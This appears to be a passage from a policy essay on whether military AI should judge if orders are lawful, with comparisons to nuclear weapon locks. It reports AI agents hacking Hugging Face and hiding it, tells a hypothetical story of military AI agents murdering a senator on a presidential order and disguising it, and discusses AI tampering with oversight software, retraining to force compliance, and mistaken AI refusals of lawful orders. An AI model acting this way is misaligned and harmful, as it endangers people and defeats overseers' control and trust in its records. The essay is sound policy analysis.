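A PAL only has to compare one number with another, whereas deciding whether an order is lawful requires interpretation. Many legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate the law into code rule by rule, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can now read laws as they are written. In the 2023 test results they cite, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, but models recalled the right rule only 59.2 percent of the time.

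Today's models know the law much better than earlier ones did, and legal knowledge may no longer be the main difficulty. It is often harder to establish the facts, such as whether anyone is on a bus beside a radar. Courts also disagree, as two federal courts did in 2026 over whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. An AI system ordered to carry out the government's measures against the company would have had to take a side before either court ruled.

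Even who may give an order can be unclear. In July 1945 General Carl Spaatz received a directive to drop the first atomic bomb on Japan. Knight-Boyle shows that it cited the approval of the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff but did not mention President Truman. A system that required the president's authorization would have rejected the directive. But no written rule reserved the decision to the president until the National Security Council wrote one in 1948, and Truman later insisted that the decision had been his.

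A military AI could refuse only plainly unlawful orders and ask about unclear ones. Soldiers work under a similar rule, with a duty to disobey some unlawful orders but not to judge every order. Developers are moving toward giving models more discretion. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. That is sensible guidance for filling a gap in an order, but it doesn't by itself settle what to do when the intent behind the order is unlawful.

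### An order from the president

A PAL helps a president control subordinates without constraining the president, but AI that follows the law might constrain the president too. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the issue with a story set in 2032. President Palmer, who is losing an election to Senator Stephens, uses an AI adviser to send a secret order to "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of military AI agents. The agents learn that the senator's self-driving bus will cross a bridge in Michigan, so they hack the bus and steer it off the bridge. They imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it.

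In the story, the AI adviser can transmit orders so that the president keeps control of the forces if the secretary of defense is out of reach in a crisis. This guards against the kind of breakdown that worried Eisenhower, but the adviser transmits the murder order as reliably as it would a lawful one. Only the check on legal limits could have stopped the order, which would have passed a check on identity because it came from the commander in chief. Lawyers dispute whether the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity would protect such a president from prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the order would be unlawful either way, and that a soldier would have a duty to disobey it.

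Many Americans might welcome some check on the president. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. The poll did not cover whether they would rather trust an AI model, and nuclear launch would be a bad place to start using one as a check. A mistaken refusal to launch could undermine deterrence, and Congress has already declared that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons should require positive human action.

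For other orders, a refusal need not be a veto. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI, which is to guide the company's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the code would forbid the AI from resisting correction or shutdown and would treat any violation as a failure.

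A military system could combine these rules with a duty to decline unlawful orders. It would refuse to hack the bus but would not stop the president from switching it off and giving the job to people, who would have their own duty to disobey such orders. This arrangement would be weak if the system had to accept correction from anyone with access, because the president could have technicians retrain it until it complied. So the authority check would have to cover changes to the system as well as orders to it.

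### Testing a lock and testing a model

Testers can't check an AI model completely, as they can a four-digit lock, so some faults will appear only in use. BNN Bloomberg reports that in July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the hack "a warning shot".

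One hack doesn't show how often a military system would fail, but the attempts to hide it matter for inspections. Inspectors could put little trust in the system's record of the orders it had carried out if the AI could alter that record, so separate software would have to keep it.

An AI could also do serious harm without receiving an unlawful order. Suppose a unit tells its AI that an exercise is a simulation and that it may attack every computer it finds, but somebody has connected the exercise to the internet by mistake. The AI might then break into real systems while following its orders exactly.

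Checking the sender's signature would not prevent this, because the order would be genuine. An enemy could exploit the same weakness without forging an order, by making the system treat real targets as simulated ones.

Engineers can reduce how much depends on the model. Ordinary software outside it could check the signature and the register, and keep the aircraft's weapons locked until both checks passed. Engineers could test that software much more fully than the model, though still less fully than a four-digit lock. The model could then withhold an attack but not authorize one. However, the outside software would have to resist tampering by the AI, just as a PAL has to resist tampering by the crew beside the weapon, and the Hugging Face hack shows that AI agents can break into computers. Later PALs disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, but somebody who stole a copy of a model could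 try millions of inputs on it in private until one got past its training.

### The case for leaving the law to officers and courts

An officer could accept all of these precautions and still think that a machine should not judge whether orders are lawful. American military law lets subordinates infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless it is patently illegal. Forces need that presumption because they could not fight if every order started a legal argument. When an order is doubtful, officers can consult military lawyers, and courts can later hear both sides and examine the evidence. The AI would have to judge within seconds, from whatever its sensors reported.

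Nobody could court-martial an AI for a bad judgment either. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls their central innovation. But a finding that the AI had breached a duty would give little satisfaction to a commander who had lost a ship because the AI declined a lawful order.

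The military also has reason to fear the scale of a mistake. An officer who misreads the law usually stops one unit, but the same error in a model could stop every unit that uses it on the same day. Lemnitzer worried that rushing the locks might in effect disarm American forces by accident. An enemy could try to do this on purpose by learning what triggers a refusal and then, for example, parking buses beside all its radars.

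These are good reasons to keep the AI's power to decline narrow wherever an officer must still act before an order takes effect. The AI can ask its question, record the answer and then carry out the order unless the order is patently illegal. The argument is much weaker where AI has replaced the officer. Courts usually rule after the event, which would be too late for the people on Senator Stephens's bus, and no soldier with a duty to disobey would be left at that step. The service would then have to put an officer back or give the AI some of that duty.

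Military lawyers could make the second choice easier to accept by approving detailed limits before each operation. The AI would then mostly apply judgments officers had already made, and could refer anything unforeseen back to them.
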